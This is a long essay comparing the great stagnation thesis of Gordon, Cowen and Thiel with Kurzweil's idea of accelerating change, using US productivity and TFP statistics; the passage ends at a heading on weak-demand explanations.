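# The Great Stagnation Thesis and the Idea of Accelerating Change

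## What the productivity figures measure and what accelerating change claims

The great stagnation thesis holds that useful innovation has slowed since about 1970, above all in the United States, and that output and incomes have grown more slowly as a result. The idea of accelerating change is nearly the opposite, that technological progress as a whole speeds up over time. Many who believe this also expect a singularity, a period in which change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too deep to foresee.

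Both ideas found a large audience in 2011. In January the economist Tyler Cowen (2011) argued in *The Great Stagnation* that Americans had spent forty years using up the easy sources of growth and had reached a technological plateau. Four weeks later Time ran a cover story on the singularity movement under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The inventor Ray Kurzweil had picked 2045 as the date of the singularity (MIT Libraries, 2011). In October the venture capitalist Peter Thiel took the pessimistic side in "The End of the Future", an essay in National Review. The Stanford Review discussed the essay soon afterwards in *Is It the End of the Future*.

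Much of the later debate depends on an inference in Thiel's essay. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* reproduces the passage, in which Thiel argues that real scientific and technical progress ought to make people richer and, conversely, that small economic gains may mean progress has been small too. The inference is appealing because economic growth is easier to count than scientific progress. But output can also grow slowly because customers spend too little to keep everyone at work, or because firms are slow to adopt existing inventions. How far the inference holds depends on what the productivity statistics count.

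### Output per hour and the unexplained remainder

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook that sets out these definitions, lists new technology among the things that raise it, along with more skilled workers, better management, larger scale and more equipment. If a haulage crew shares one lorry and the firm buys a second of the same model, output per hour will probably rise without any new technology.

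Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to strip the extra equipment out. It is the part of output growth left over after growth in labour and capital is accounted for. The method, growth accounting, goes back to a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow. Solow wrote output Q as

Q = A × f(K, L)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the state of technology. A sits outside the function, so a rise in A lifts output from any given mix of workers and machines. Nobody can observe A directly. Solow's step was to work out its growth from things that statisticians can observe:

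growth of A = growth of Q − (capital's share × growth of K) − (labour's share × growth of L)

Each input's share is its fraction of total costs, and the shares add up to one. Using them this way means assuming that markets are competitive, so that firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, and that doubling both inputs exactly doubles output.

The year 2019 makes a convenient example. According to the first estimates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multifactor Productivity Trends* (2020) ("multifactor productivity" is the bureau's older name for TFP), output in the American private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.7%. Capital services, meaning the use that firms got out of their equipment, buildings and software, grew by 2.9%. Labour input, which is hours worked with an adjustment for the age, education and sex of the workforce, grew by 1.1%. The bureau's rounded figures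 imply a cost share of about 0.4 for capital, which leaves 0.6 for labour. So:

- capital contributed 0.4 × 2.9 = 1.16 percentage points
- labour contributed 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66 points
- the remainder, TFP growth, was 2.7 − 1.16 − 0.66 = 0.88 points, which the bureau rounds to 0.9%

About a third of the year's growth came from neither more labour nor more capital. Subtracting the 0.8% rise in hours leaves growth in output per hour of 1.9%. Capital per hour grew by 2.1% and has a weight of 0.4, so it contributed 0.84 points. A better qualified workforce contributed just under 0.2 points, and TFP the other 0.9.

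The economist Chad Syverson calls TFP the more direct measure of what an economy is able to produce, because a change in the mix of inputs can change labour productivity without changing that ability. But TFP is a rough proxy for technical progress. Solow equated the remainder with technical change, whereas the bureau's handbook also includes economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources between firms. An invention that no firm has yet used does not raise TFP. Because TFP is calculated by subtraction, it is also affected by errors in every other term. The bureau revised its estimate of TFP growth in 2017 from 0.4% to 0.6%. Figures for single years are weak evidence about stagnation, which is a question about decades.

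### The American record to 2019

All sides argue over the long series in the economist Robert Gordon's *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018). Gordon measures growth between years with nearly the same unemployment rate (5.2% in 1920, 5.0% in 1970, 4.6% in 2006 and 4.7% at the end of 2016), so that booms and recessions do not distort the comparison. The first three rows below are Gordon's figures, in percent a year for the whole US economy. The last row is derived from the third.

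| | 1920–1970 | 1970–2006 | 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (real GDP) | 3.71 | 3.17 | 1.35 |
| Hours of work | 0.89 | 1.42 | 0.38 |
| Output per hour | 2.82 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Years for output per hour to double | 25 | 40 | 72 |

The difference between 2.8% and 1% annual growth becomes very large as it compounds. Over a lifetime of 75 years, output per hour grows about eightfold at 2.8% and roughly doubles at 1%. Even 1% a year is exponential growth. "Stagnation" in this debate nearly always means a lower growth rate, and hardly anyone claims that progress has stopped.

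Only output per hour bears on innovation, because GDP growth also depends on how many hours people work. After 1970 GDP growth fell by only about half a point, because women were entering paid work and the baby-boom generation was reaching working age. The extra hours offset half of a much larger fall in productivity growth. After 2006 GDP growth fell by 1.82 points, of which slower growth in hours accounts for 1.04 and slower productivity growth for 0.78. The dismal GDP figures of the 2010s therefore reflect demography and people leaving the labour force more than they reflect technology.

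Gordon's middle column also averages over a revival. Gordon calls 1996 to 2006 the "rapid growth decade", and the years from 1970 to 1996 must therefore have run below 1.75%. Syverson puts labour productivity growth at nearly 3.0% a year in 1995–2004, as fast as in the golden age before 1970, and at about 1.5% in the 2010s. (That is higher than Gordon's 0.97% partly because the years differ. Many quoted figures also cover only the business sector, whereas Gordon includes government, whose output statisticians estimate largely from what its employees earn, a method that leaves little room for productivity growth.)

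Growth accounting shows more clearly what the revival consisted of. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sources of Growth in Real Output in the Private Business Sector, 1987-2018*, TFP growth rises from 0.5% a year in 1990–95 to 1.6% in 1995–2000, while capital's contribution to output growth rises from 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points. Firms were investing heavily and also getting more out of each unit of input. Investment then cooled, but TFP still grew 1.4% a year until 2007, after which its growth fell to 0.4%.

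Later revisions have softened that drop slightly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) splits growth in output per hour in the private nonfarm business sector as follows, in percentage points a year:

| | Output per hour | From more capital per hour | From workforce composition | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
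| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Growth in output per hour fell by 1.2 percentage points after 2007. Slower TFP growth accounts for 0.7 points of that and slower growth in capital per hour for 0.4, with the rest due to rounding. The slowdown therefore appears in TFP, the figure that comes closest to measuring technical progress. But a third of it comes from weaker investment, either because few new machines are worth buying or because firms have too few customers to need them. Growth accounting cannot distinguish between these causes.

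Hardly anyone in the debate disputes that productivity growth was fast until about 1970, slow until the mid-1990s, faster for roughly a decade, and then slow again. Participants disagree about what caused this pattern and whether the statistics miss much of the benefit people have gained from technology.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) makes a claim about a different kind of quantity, the rate of progress in an evolutionary process. Kurzweil uses that term for a process in which the more capable methods from one stage are used to create the next, and he argues that this makes the rate of progress rise exponentially. He counts technology as such a process and treats it as a continuation of biological evolution. He also argues that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, so the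 rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. He calls this double exponential growth.

Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth runs out for any single method, or "paradigm". Each one follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. He claims that a new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens. By his count, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, was the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

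Kurzweil assumes that the pace of progress doubles every decade. From this he derives his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end gives this total: ten years at double speed, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, which adds up to 20,460 years. The same method gives his other figure, a century of progress in the first 25 years (20 + 40 + 40). The weak point is the unit of progress. Kurzweil speaks of a "paradigm shift rate" and dates a series of milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web, but there is no agreed definition of a paradigm shift, and someone has to choose which milestones to include.

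For computing he offers a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to power:

V = C₁ × W

dW/dt = C₂ × V

Together these make W grow at a constant percentage rate, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially, and replaces the second equation with dW/dt = C₂ × N × V. The percentage growth rate of W is now proportional to N, so it rises exponentially too. (The closed formula in the essay does not quite match these equations, because it has time squared in the exponent, which makes the growth rate rise only linearly.) The result depends heavily on the equation for new knowledge, which assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge, however much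 engineers already know. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones are made, C₂ falls over time instead of staying constant, and the acceleration may disappear.

The charts in the essay are mostly about information technology. The central one plots calculations per second per $1,000, in constant dollars, for 49 machines across the twentieth century. Kurzweil finds that the doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and to one year when he was writing. Other charts track computer memory and magnetic storage, DNA sequencing, communications, the number of internet hosts and the shrinking size of components. These charts measure price and performance within particular technologies. A thousandfold fall in the price of a calculation adds to TFP only to the extent that people and firms spend money on calculation and find uses for more of it.

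Kurzweil did, however, apply the law to the economy, where his prediction can be checked. Writing just after the boom of the late 1990s, he cited labour productivity growth of 1.6% a year up to 1994, 2.4% after that and 5.3% in a single quarter of 2000, and interpreted these figures as the steep part of an exponential curve. He predicted that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. In the bureau's 2026 figures, private nonfarm output grew by 4.0% a year in the 1990s, so his prediction implied about 8% in the 2000s and 16% in the 2010s. The actual rates were 2.8% in 2000–2007 and 2.1% in 2007–2019. Kurzweil had argued that official statistics overstate inflation by at least a point a year because they miss improvements in quality, but a correction of that size would not make the forecast more accurate. His prediction about the economy was wrong, but his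 charts of computing prices could all be accurate even though output per hour slowed down.

### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

Kurzweil defines the singularity as technological change so fast and so deep that it amounts to a rupture in human history. He adds that growth rates would stay finite, but people with unenhanced brains would perceive a break. His forecast relies on the computing chart. He estimates that the brain can make 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections making 200 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains by about 2049. He wrote that hardware alone would not be enough, and he looked to the reverse engineering of the brain for the software.

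An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one faster. Kurzweil credits the phrase to I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about intelligent machines designing their successors without human help. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge joined the two ideas in 1993, when he told a NASA symposium that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would set off the singularity.

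Either accelerating change or an intelligence explosion could occur without the other. Kurzweil's law describes a supposed trend going back to the first cells, so a few slow decades count against it. An intelligence explosion could in principle begin after fifty years of slow improvement in most other technology, provided that AI research itself responded strongly enough to the work that AI put into it. It would show up late in the productivity statistics, since TFP rises only when firms use what the machines have invented to produce something that people buy.

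## The case that innovation slowed: Gordon, Cowen and Thiel

Robert Gordon, Tyler Cowen and Peter Thiel all start from the same American record of fast productivity growth until about 1970 and mostly slow growth afterwards. All three blame much of the slowdown on technology, but they disagree about why technological progress slowed. Thiel outlined the possible explanations for stagnation in an interview with the magazine Comment. Some economists, such as Larry Summers, trace it to weak demand. Others trace it to supply, or what the economy is able to produce, and Thiel divides their explanations into nature and culture. The nature explanation is that people made the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones are harder. The culture explanation is that plenty of discoveries are still within reach, but people have become too cautious to pursue them.

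Thiel attributes the slowdown to culture and says Cowen attributes it to nature. Gordon's history of inventions also fits the nature explanation, but his forecast for American incomes is based mostly on other factors, such as debt and retirement.

### Gordon's once-only inventions

Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, questions the assumption, mostly shared by economists since Solow, that growth is a continuous process with no natural end. British output per head grew by only about 0.2% a year between 1300 and 1700. Growth picked up slowly after 1750, peaked in the United States in the mid-twentieth century and has slowed since. Rapid progress could therefore turn out to be a single episode of about 250 years.

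Gordon divides the episode into three industrial revolutions. The first, from 1750 to 1830, brought the steam engine, cotton spinning and early railways. The second, from 1870 to 1900, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water with indoor plumbing, the telephone, the phonograph and motion pictures. The third began around 1960 with the commercial use of computers and led to the web and the mobile phone. Each time, a few basic inventions led to a long series of improvements, and growth stayed fast while people worked through them. Electricity made possible lifts, refrigerators and air conditioning, and the internal combustion engine led to lorries, aeroplanes, suburbs and interstate highways. By 1970 Americans had most of this, and the remaining improvements were smaller, such as adding ring roads and replacing window air conditioners with central ones.

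Gordon argues that growth had to slow because many of these gains could happen only once. Passengers traveled at the speed of horses and sailing ships until about 1830. By 1958 the Boeing 707 carried them at 550 miles an hour, and airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel. Homes that had been freezing in winter and stifling in summer reached a steady 72 degrees Fahrenheit, which left little to improve. The population went from 75% rural to 80% urban and cannot make the same move again. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Indoor taps ended that work, and no later improvement to them can save as much labor.

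All of this is true, but every period has had gains that could happen only once. Steamships could replace sailing ships only once, and an economist listing the gains still to come in 1870 would not have thought of electric light. Growth slows only if new gains are fewer or smaller than the ones that have run out. Gordon therefore has to show that computers were a weaker source of growth than electricity and the internal combustion engine.

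Gordon relies mainly on productivity figures. Output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1891 to 1972, but by only 1.4% from 1972 to 1996, although computers were by then printing bank statements, taking airline bookings and replacing typists. Growth rose to 2.5% in 1996–2004, as the web spread through business, and fell back to 1.3% in 2004–2012. The inventions of the late nineteenth century sustained fast growth for 81 years, compared with eight for the computer. He also measures the slowdown in dollars. In 2012 an hour of American work produced $53.90, in 2005 prices. It would have produced $49.60 on the 1972–96 trend and $83.20 on the 1948–72 trend. The revival of the late 1990s recovered $4.30 of the $33.60 gap between the two trends, or about 13%.

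Gordon admits that slow growth in output per head between 1906 and 1928 is a puzzle, since electricity, cars and plumbing were then spreading through American cities. If growth could stay slow for that long while electricity spread, eight years of poor figures after 2004 are a short time in which to dismiss the web. Gordon replies that the computer revolution began in 1960 and that its follow-up improvements came much faster than those of earlier revolutions.

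He also put a choice to his lecture audiences. Under option A they keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop with access to Amazon, but may use nothing invented since. Under option B they get everything up to 2012, including Facebook and the iPad, but have to carry their water in and their waste out, and walk to an outhouse at three in the morning in the rain. The audiences laughed, because option A was so obviously better. (Gordon had not tried the question on a roomful of 15-year-olds.)

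The choice is a good antidote to excitement about gadgets, but it is weak evidence of a slowdown because it compares the entire benefit of one of the greatest inventions in history with ten years of additions to another. People in 1960 would probably have given up everything invented in the 1950s to keep their plumbing, even though productivity was growing quickly at the time. A fairer test would compare progress over two periods of equal length. Cowen suggested one in a comment on Econlib (2011): would shoppers find it easier to choose the 1957 mail-order catalogue over one from forty years earlier, or the 1997 catalogue over the one from 1957? Cowen thought the earlier step could still be the larger one even if the later goods were very good.

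Gordon tells the history at length in his 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. In a passage that Fortune (2016) quoted, he writes that progress "occurs much more rapidly in some times than others". He adds that the boom of the 1990s made this hard to see.

### The exercise in subtraction

The second half of the 2012 paper does not depend on innovation slowing. Gordon starts with the 1987–2007 growth rate of GDP per head, 1.8% a year, and assumes that innovation will keep contributing as much as it did then. He considers this generous because those years include the internet boom, and matching them would take another invention with a similar effect. He then subtracts the effects of six "headwinds", forces he expects to hold back American living standards regardless of innovation. The doubling times in the last column follow from his growth rates.

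| Step | Points subtracted | Growth left (% a year) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation as in 1987–2007 | – | 1.8 | 39 |
| Retirement of the baby boomers | 0.2 | 1.6 | 44 |
| End of the rise in education | 0.2 | 1.4 | 50 |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 | 0.9 | 77 |
| Globalisation | 0.2 | 0.7 | 99 |
| Energy and environment | 0.2 | 0.5 | 139 |
| Household and government debt | 0.3 | 0.2 | 347 |

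Gordon's subtraction for retirement is close to simple arithmetic. Women's move into paid work had raised hours worked per head, and retirement lowers them because pensioners still count in the population. For education, he relies on estimates by the economist Dale Jorgenson and colleagues. For most of the twentieth century, American workers became more productive per hour as their schooling rose, but schooling levelled off more than twenty years before Gordon wrote.

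To account for inequality, Gordon switches from GDP per head to the living standards of the bottom 99% of the income distribution. Average household income grew by 1.3% a year from 1993 to 2008, but the bottom 99% gained only 0.75% a year because the top 1% took 52% of the increase. He projects that gap of about half a percentage point into the future. He also expects globalisation to lower average income and increase inequality, because foreign workers compete with Americans through outsourcing and imports. Energy taxes would leave households less to spend on other things. Finally, American households owed 133% of a year's disposable income in 2007, and while they and the government pay down debt, consumption has to grow more slowly than production.

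Gordon supports some of these steps better than others. His estimates for demography and education are detailed, and they bring growth in GDP per head down to 1.4%, the forecast he had made before the financial crisis. The inequality figure reflects a real trend that may or may not continue. He gives reasons but no calculation for the last three headwinds, which together subtract 0.7 percentage points. He admits that he chose the end point of 0.2% for "shock value", to match the growth rate of medieval and early modern Britain, and says that any figure below 1% would make his point.

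Several headwinds are also temporary. A carbon tax slows the growth of household spending only while the tax is rising, and debt repayment works the same way. Inequality could rise for longer, but if it took half a percentage point a year off the income growth of the bottom 99% for fifty years, they would have 22% less income than if they had kept up with the average. The exercise makes sense as a warning about the next 20 to 50 years, which is how Gordon presents it. It gives much less support to the curve he draws to 2100, in which American income per head takes nearly a century to double, from $44,800 to $87,000. The previous two doublings took 28 and 31 years.

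Gordon also limits his forecast to the United States, and guesses that a Canadian or Swedish economist would be far less alarmed. That limit makes more sense for the headwinds than for the history of inventions, since other countries have different schools and debts. Inventions such as air conditioning work the same way everywhere, so a worldwide shortage of basic inventions should affect every rich country. Gordon concentrates on the United States because it has led the world in productivity since the late nineteenth century. A country behind the leader can grow quickly by copying, whereas the leader's growth depends on innovation. This is a good reason to judge technical progress by American productivity. But American household debt has no obvious bearing on how fast technology advances, and Gordon accepts that other countries might move ahead.

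### Cowen's low-hanging fruit

Cowen covers some of the same ground in a much shorter book, *The Great Stagnation*. He argues that since colonial times Americans had lived off three kinds of "low-hanging fruit", meaning gains that took little effort. *Not so stagnant*, a review of the book, lists them as free land, technological breakthroughs and "smart but uneducated kids". Cowen thinks Americans had picked most of the fruit by about 1970 but went on behaving as if growth would continue at the old rate.

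Education is the best supported of the three, even according to the economist David Henderson, who wrote a hostile review of the book for the Cato Institute. He repeats Cowen's figures. In 1900, 6.4% of Americans of the right age graduated from high school. The share peaked at 80% in the late 1960s and had slipped to about 74% when Cowen wrote. One American in 400 went to college in 1900, compared with 40% of those aged 18 to 24 in the 2000s. An economy can gain only once from starting to send most of its bright farm children to school. Gordon reasons the same way about plumbing and about schooling, which is one of his headwinds.

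The end of cheap land is a poor explanation for a slowdown in the 1970s. By Cowen's own account, cheap land ran out at the end of the nineteenth century, seventy years before the slowdown. Henderson adds that rent fell from between 6% and 8% of national income in the first decade of the twentieth century to only 2.2% in 2009, which suggests that land matters less than it did.

For technology, Cowen uses a count of innovations by the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who divided the number of important innovations each year by world population. The ratio peaked in 1873 and fell steeply after 1955. Henderson points out that the ratio can fall because population grows. Huebner's figure dropped by about 60% while world population quadrupled, so the number of innovations a year rose by about 60% (0.4 × 4 = 1.6). Dividing by population also makes little sense if the aim is to measure progress, because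 a billion people can use the same invention as easily as a million. Yamamura, in *Systemic Slowdown*, also objects that Huebner selected his innovations by highly subjective criteria, and that Cowen applies worldwide data to the American economy without explaining why. The ratio could still be useful for studying how productive inventors are, but it fails as a measure of how much technology is improving people's lives.

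Cowen has better evidence in the work of the economist Charles Jones, who found that 80% of American growth between 1950 and 1993 came from applying existing ideas in a way that would be hard to repeat. Henderson replies that nobody can know the future, which is true but does not refute the finding.

Cowen argued that the internet had not restored growth because it brings in little revenue and creates few jobs, and because people benefit from it only if they choose to use it, unlike a paved road or a flush toilet. Henderson thinks this overlooks the internet's role in production. A shopper who never goes online still gains if a retailer has used the internet to cut its costs.

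### What the median family's income measures

Cowen's main evidence of a slowdown is the income of the median family, the family with as many others above it as below. Had this income kept growing at its earlier postwar rate, he writes, it would have been over $90,000 by the time of the book. But rising inequality can hold down the median even when technology is progressing well. Asymptosis' *It's Not the Innovation, It's the Distribution* includes figures compiled by the sociologist Lane Kenworthy that show how much this matters. They are annual growth rates in percent, after inflation.

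| | 1947–1973 | 1973–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per family | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Median family income | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Growth in median income fell by 2.0 points and growth in GDP per family by 0.9 points. Slower growth in GDP per family therefore accounts for a little under half of the slowdown at the median. The rest comes from median income falling behind GDP per family, largely because richer families received most of the gains.

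Median family income was $64,000 in 2007, about $13,000 more than in 1973. If it had kept growing at 2.7% a year, it would have reached about $126,000. At 1.7% a year, the rate for GDP per family, it would have reached about $90,000, which is Cowen's figure. The gap between $64,000 and $90,000 therefore shows how unequally Americans shared the growth they had, and the remaining gap up to $126,000 is the effect of slower growth. Looking at the same divergence between median income and GDP, a writer on Econlib (2011) concluded that "the Great Stagnation becomes the Great Redistribution". Running out of easy inventions should depress GDP per head as well as median income, but GDP per head had held up fairly well.

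Another objection, from the economist Russ Roberts, is that the median figures can give the impression that families have made no gains since 1973, although Cowen often concedes that living standards have risen and that only their growth has slowed. The median family of 2007 is not the same family as in 1973, because people move up and down the income distribution over their lives. Every divorce also turns one household into two smaller ones, which lowers the median without anyone's wages falling.

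The most effective of Cowen's three replies was to change the measure. In Marginal Revolution's *The history of U.S. productivity, in a nutshell* (2011), he complained that his critics preferred to attack the use of median income and avoided total factor productivity (TFP), which points to the same conclusion and does not depend on how income is distributed. He quoted the economic historian Alexander Field, who found that TFP growth "ground to an almost complete halt between 1973 and 1995". Output per hour kept rising in those years almost entirely because workers had more equipment.

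The economist David Beckworth, who had been sceptical of the book, checked this against a quarterly TFP series. He reported in Macro Market Musings (2011) that he was now "far less skeptical", and that the gains from the internet looked much smaller than those the 1947–1973 trend would have brought. He still wondered how much of the gain in services statisticians were missing. A reader of the post added a longer run of estimates, mostly Field's, which showed TFP growing by 2.8% a year in 1929–41, 1.9% in 1948–73, 0.5% in 1973–95 and 1.5% in 1995–2005. The last figure is a problem for Cowen's idea of a forty-year plateau, since TFP grew at about three-quarters of its postwar pace for about a decade.

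Another reply was that the median matters in its own right. Cowen wrote in a comment on Econlib (2011) that the slowdown was "striking, not slight" for the typical family, and perhaps for the typical voter. That is a good reason to care about median income, but it doesn't show that technology caused the slowdown.

Cowen also argued that inequality and slow innovation are separate problems, and that solving the second would reduce much of the harm from the first. If innovation returned to its 1890–1930 pace, he said in The New York Times' *Tyler Cowen on Inequality and What Really Ails America* (2014), the middle class and the poor would gain enormously from new goods, whether or not inequality rose. In the book he had tried to link the two problems more closely by citing recent innovations that mainly benefit the well-off. Henderson noted that he gave no aggregate figures for this. Without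 them the link is a conjecture, and the TFP series is better evidence for Cowen's thesis.

The book's subtitle says that America will eventually "feel better". Cowen thought that major discoveries were delayed, not over. He expected some to come from China and India, which had been growing by adopting existing technology and might soon begin to add inventions of their own. His chief recommendation was to raise the social status of scientists. In The Money Illusion's *Review of The Great Stagnation*, the economist Scott Sumner wondered how realistic this was. By 2013 Cowen was expecting great breakthroughs, but he thought that the gains would go to the owners of capital and intellectual property. Wei's *Glass half full?* quotes him as saying that the stagnation would end "for a lot of people but not everyone". The case for recovery is the weakest part of his argument. More researchers would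 help, but if the remaining discoveries really are harder, he needed to estimate how many more it would take.

### Thiel's bits and atoms

Thiel criticizes the direction of progress as well as its speed. He argues that since about 1970 innovation has been rapid in the world of bits, meaning computers, software and the internet, but much slower in the world of atoms, which includes energy, transport and medicine. He told Comment that the meaning of the word "technology" had narrowed as a result. In the 1960s it brought to mind rockets, supersonic aircraft and new crops as well as computers. *No Death no taxes*, a 2011 magazine profile of Thiel, quotes the opening line of a manifesto that his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, published that year: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters". (Twitter messages were then limited to 140 characters.) Two years later he described American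 innovation as "somewhere between dire straits and dead", according to The Economist's *Has the ideas machine broken down* (2013).

In "The End of the Future", Thiel goes through the fields one by one. He argues that travel speeds rose for centuries, then fell when airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003, and that airport security added further delays (extract in Growth Matters, *Peter Thiel*, 2011). Bruce Gibney's manifesto for Founders Fund, *What happened to the future?*, makes the same point about crossing the Atlantic. It also puts the price of launching a kilogram into orbit at about $19,000, hardly changed since the 1960s.

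A collection of Thiel's statements by Ngo and Nixon quotes the essay at length on the other fields. After inflation, oil cost more in 2011 than in the crisis of 1979–80. The nuclear industry had promised electricity "too cheap to meter" in 1954, but by 2011 Thiel would not have encouraged a student to go into nuclear engineering. In 1974 President Nixon called for full energy independence within six years, whereas in 2011 President Obama called for one-third independence from oil by 2020. Thiel also noted that coal makes up 40% of rail freight, and he took the $44 billion that the investor Warren Buffett had just put into a railway as a bet on the past.

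In farming, grain yields rose by 126% between 1950 and 1980, or about 2.8% a year, and by 47% over the next three decades, or about 1.3% a year. In medicine, politicians in 1970 had promised victory over cancer within six years. Drug companies were closing research departments, and Founders Fund put the number of new drugs each year well below its average for the previous quarter-century. Thiel also cites life expectancy for American men, which rose by 4.7 years between 1970 and 1990, from 67.1 to 71.8, and by 3.8 years over the next two decades, to 75.6. The slowdown is real but modest, and hard to reconcile with claims that innovation is nearly dead.

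Anyone can make a case like this by choosing the right examples, and Thiel's have aged unevenly. Oil prices more than halved in 2014, and solar power, which he expected to remain much more expensive than oil, became far cheaper over the following decade. The comparison with old forecasts also depends on which forecasts are chosen. Isegoria's *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* quotes the management writer Peter Drucker, who complained in 1967 that economic development had "gone sterile" since 1913. Drucker wrote that, apart from plastics, the main growth industries of the past fifty years all used technologies well known before the First World War. Thiel looks back on the 1960s as a time of confidence, and productivity was growing fast, but Drucker already worried about a lack of basic inventions. If he was right, productivity can grow quickly for half a century on old inventions, and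 a decade's growth rate is a poor measure of how inventive it is.

Thiel anticipates the objection that he has picked examples to suit his case. He writes that no one can weigh progress in cryptography against progress in nanotechnology and hundreds of other fields, each of which takes half a lifetime to master. He therefore infers the pace of progress from incomes. Between 1973 and 2011, median incomes rose by only 10% and mean incomes by 29%, or about 0.7% a year. He concludes that progress in computers and failure in energy had roughly cancelled each other out.

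Thiel's use of the mean avoids Cowen's difficulty with inequality, but mean income can also grow slowly because demand is weak or because profits take a larger share of output. Thiel also suspects that official statistics understate inflation, which would mean that real incomes have done even worse than they appear to. Kurzweil wanted to correct the same statistics in the opposite direction, to allow for faster progress. Thiel sometimes overstates the contrast with the past. In a 2012 debate he said that wages had risen sixfold between 1932 and 1972. That would take growth of 4.6% a year, whereas output per hour grew at 2.8% in the half-century to 1970, enough to triple in forty years. His starting year was also one of the worst of the Depression.

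Some critics reject the division into bits and atoms. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) points out that digital technology has changed logistics, farming and drug discovery, so it is wrong to count it as a separate and less real kind of progress. Thiel replies that the gains from computers in other industries have been moderate. In the collection by Ngo and Nixon, he says that email has transformed how people communicate but takes up so much of their time that it has made them only a little more productive.

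In a later conversation he made a calculation that is in tension with his own thesis. If manufacturing is 60% of an economy and its productivity grows by 5% a year, it adds 3 percentage points to total growth. If manufacturing shrinks to 20%, the same 5% adds only 1 point. Most people now work in services such as nursing, teaching and waiting tables, which are hard to automate. On this reasoning, overall productivity growth can slow even while engineers improve factories as fast as ever, so slow growth is not evidence that innovation has failed.

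### Nature or culture

Gordon and Thiel both note that passenger travel has stopped getting faster, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Gordon sees the move from the horse to the jet as a one-time gain that is now over. Thiel accepts that high fuel costs are the official reason for slower flights, but he treats those costs as another failure, since better energy technology would have made fuel cheap. In Comment he traces such failures to a fear of things going wrong. He says that dosing errors killed fifteen or twenty people when doctors first tested the polio vaccine in the 1950s, and that after a similar accident today nobody would get another chance for twenty years. He similarly criticizes opponents of nuclear power and the zoning rules that he believes kept fast public transport out of the San Francisco Bay Area.

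Henderson otherwise gives the stagnation thesis little credit, but in his review for the Cato Institute he agrees that progress in pharmaceuticals seems to have slowed. He blames the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for continually raising the hurdles for new drugs, and thinks Cowen missed the most obvious low-hanging fruit, deregulation. Thiel was less certain of the cause in 2011. "The End of the Future" offers three possible reasons for the shortage of new drugs: the FDA, the quality of today's scientists and the "incredible complexity of human biology".

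The contrast between bits and atoms doesn't show whether culture or nature explains the slowdown, because it fits both accounts. Software faces few regulators and has advanced quickly, as the culture account predicts. But computing was also the youngest of the fields Thiel compares, and on the nature account a young field should have the most left to discover. Rockets are a better test. Launch prices stayed flat for about forty years, as if they had reached a natural limit. By the time of the manifesto, SpaceX, one of Founders Fund's own investments, seemed on course to cut them to about a tenth without any new physics, and its Falcon rockets later came close. Evidently something other than natural limits had kept launch prices high. However, one field proves little about the others, and Founders Fund had a commercial interest in the idea that ambitious engineering was the neglected opportunity.

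Thiel has since looked for a deeper cause. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, he suggests that the atomic bomb made people wonder whether science was a trap. He thinks stagnation set in only 25 years later because cultural change starts in childhood, and baby boomers raised on Dr. Seuss instead of adventure stories grew up less eager to go to the moon. This is much harder to test than the claim about regulation, because a 25-year delay is long enough to connect the slowdown to almost anything that happened in the 1940s.

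Cowen's position is less "natural" than Thiel makes it sound, since raising the status of scientists is a cultural remedy. The two men still differ about what to do. Thiel told Comment that people who believe the low-hanging fruit is gone end up recommending some form of austerity, in which everyone adapts to slow growth, whereas people could fix a cultural failure. The difference came up in Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, when Cowen asked which number he should watch to know that the great stagnation was over. Thiel would not name one. He did not think the stagnation would end or continue automatically, because that depended on whether people chose to end it.

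## Weak demand as a rival explanation of slow growth

Gordon, Cowen and Thiel all think that the American economy's capacity to produce has grown too slowly. In the 2010s the economist Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, put much of the blame on weak spending instead. He argued that firms could have produced more but had too few customers. He called this secular stagnation ("secular" here means long-lasting). The term is easy to confuse with Cowen's great stagnation, especially because the older theory it comes from was partly about a shortage of inventions.

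### Hansen's missing investment

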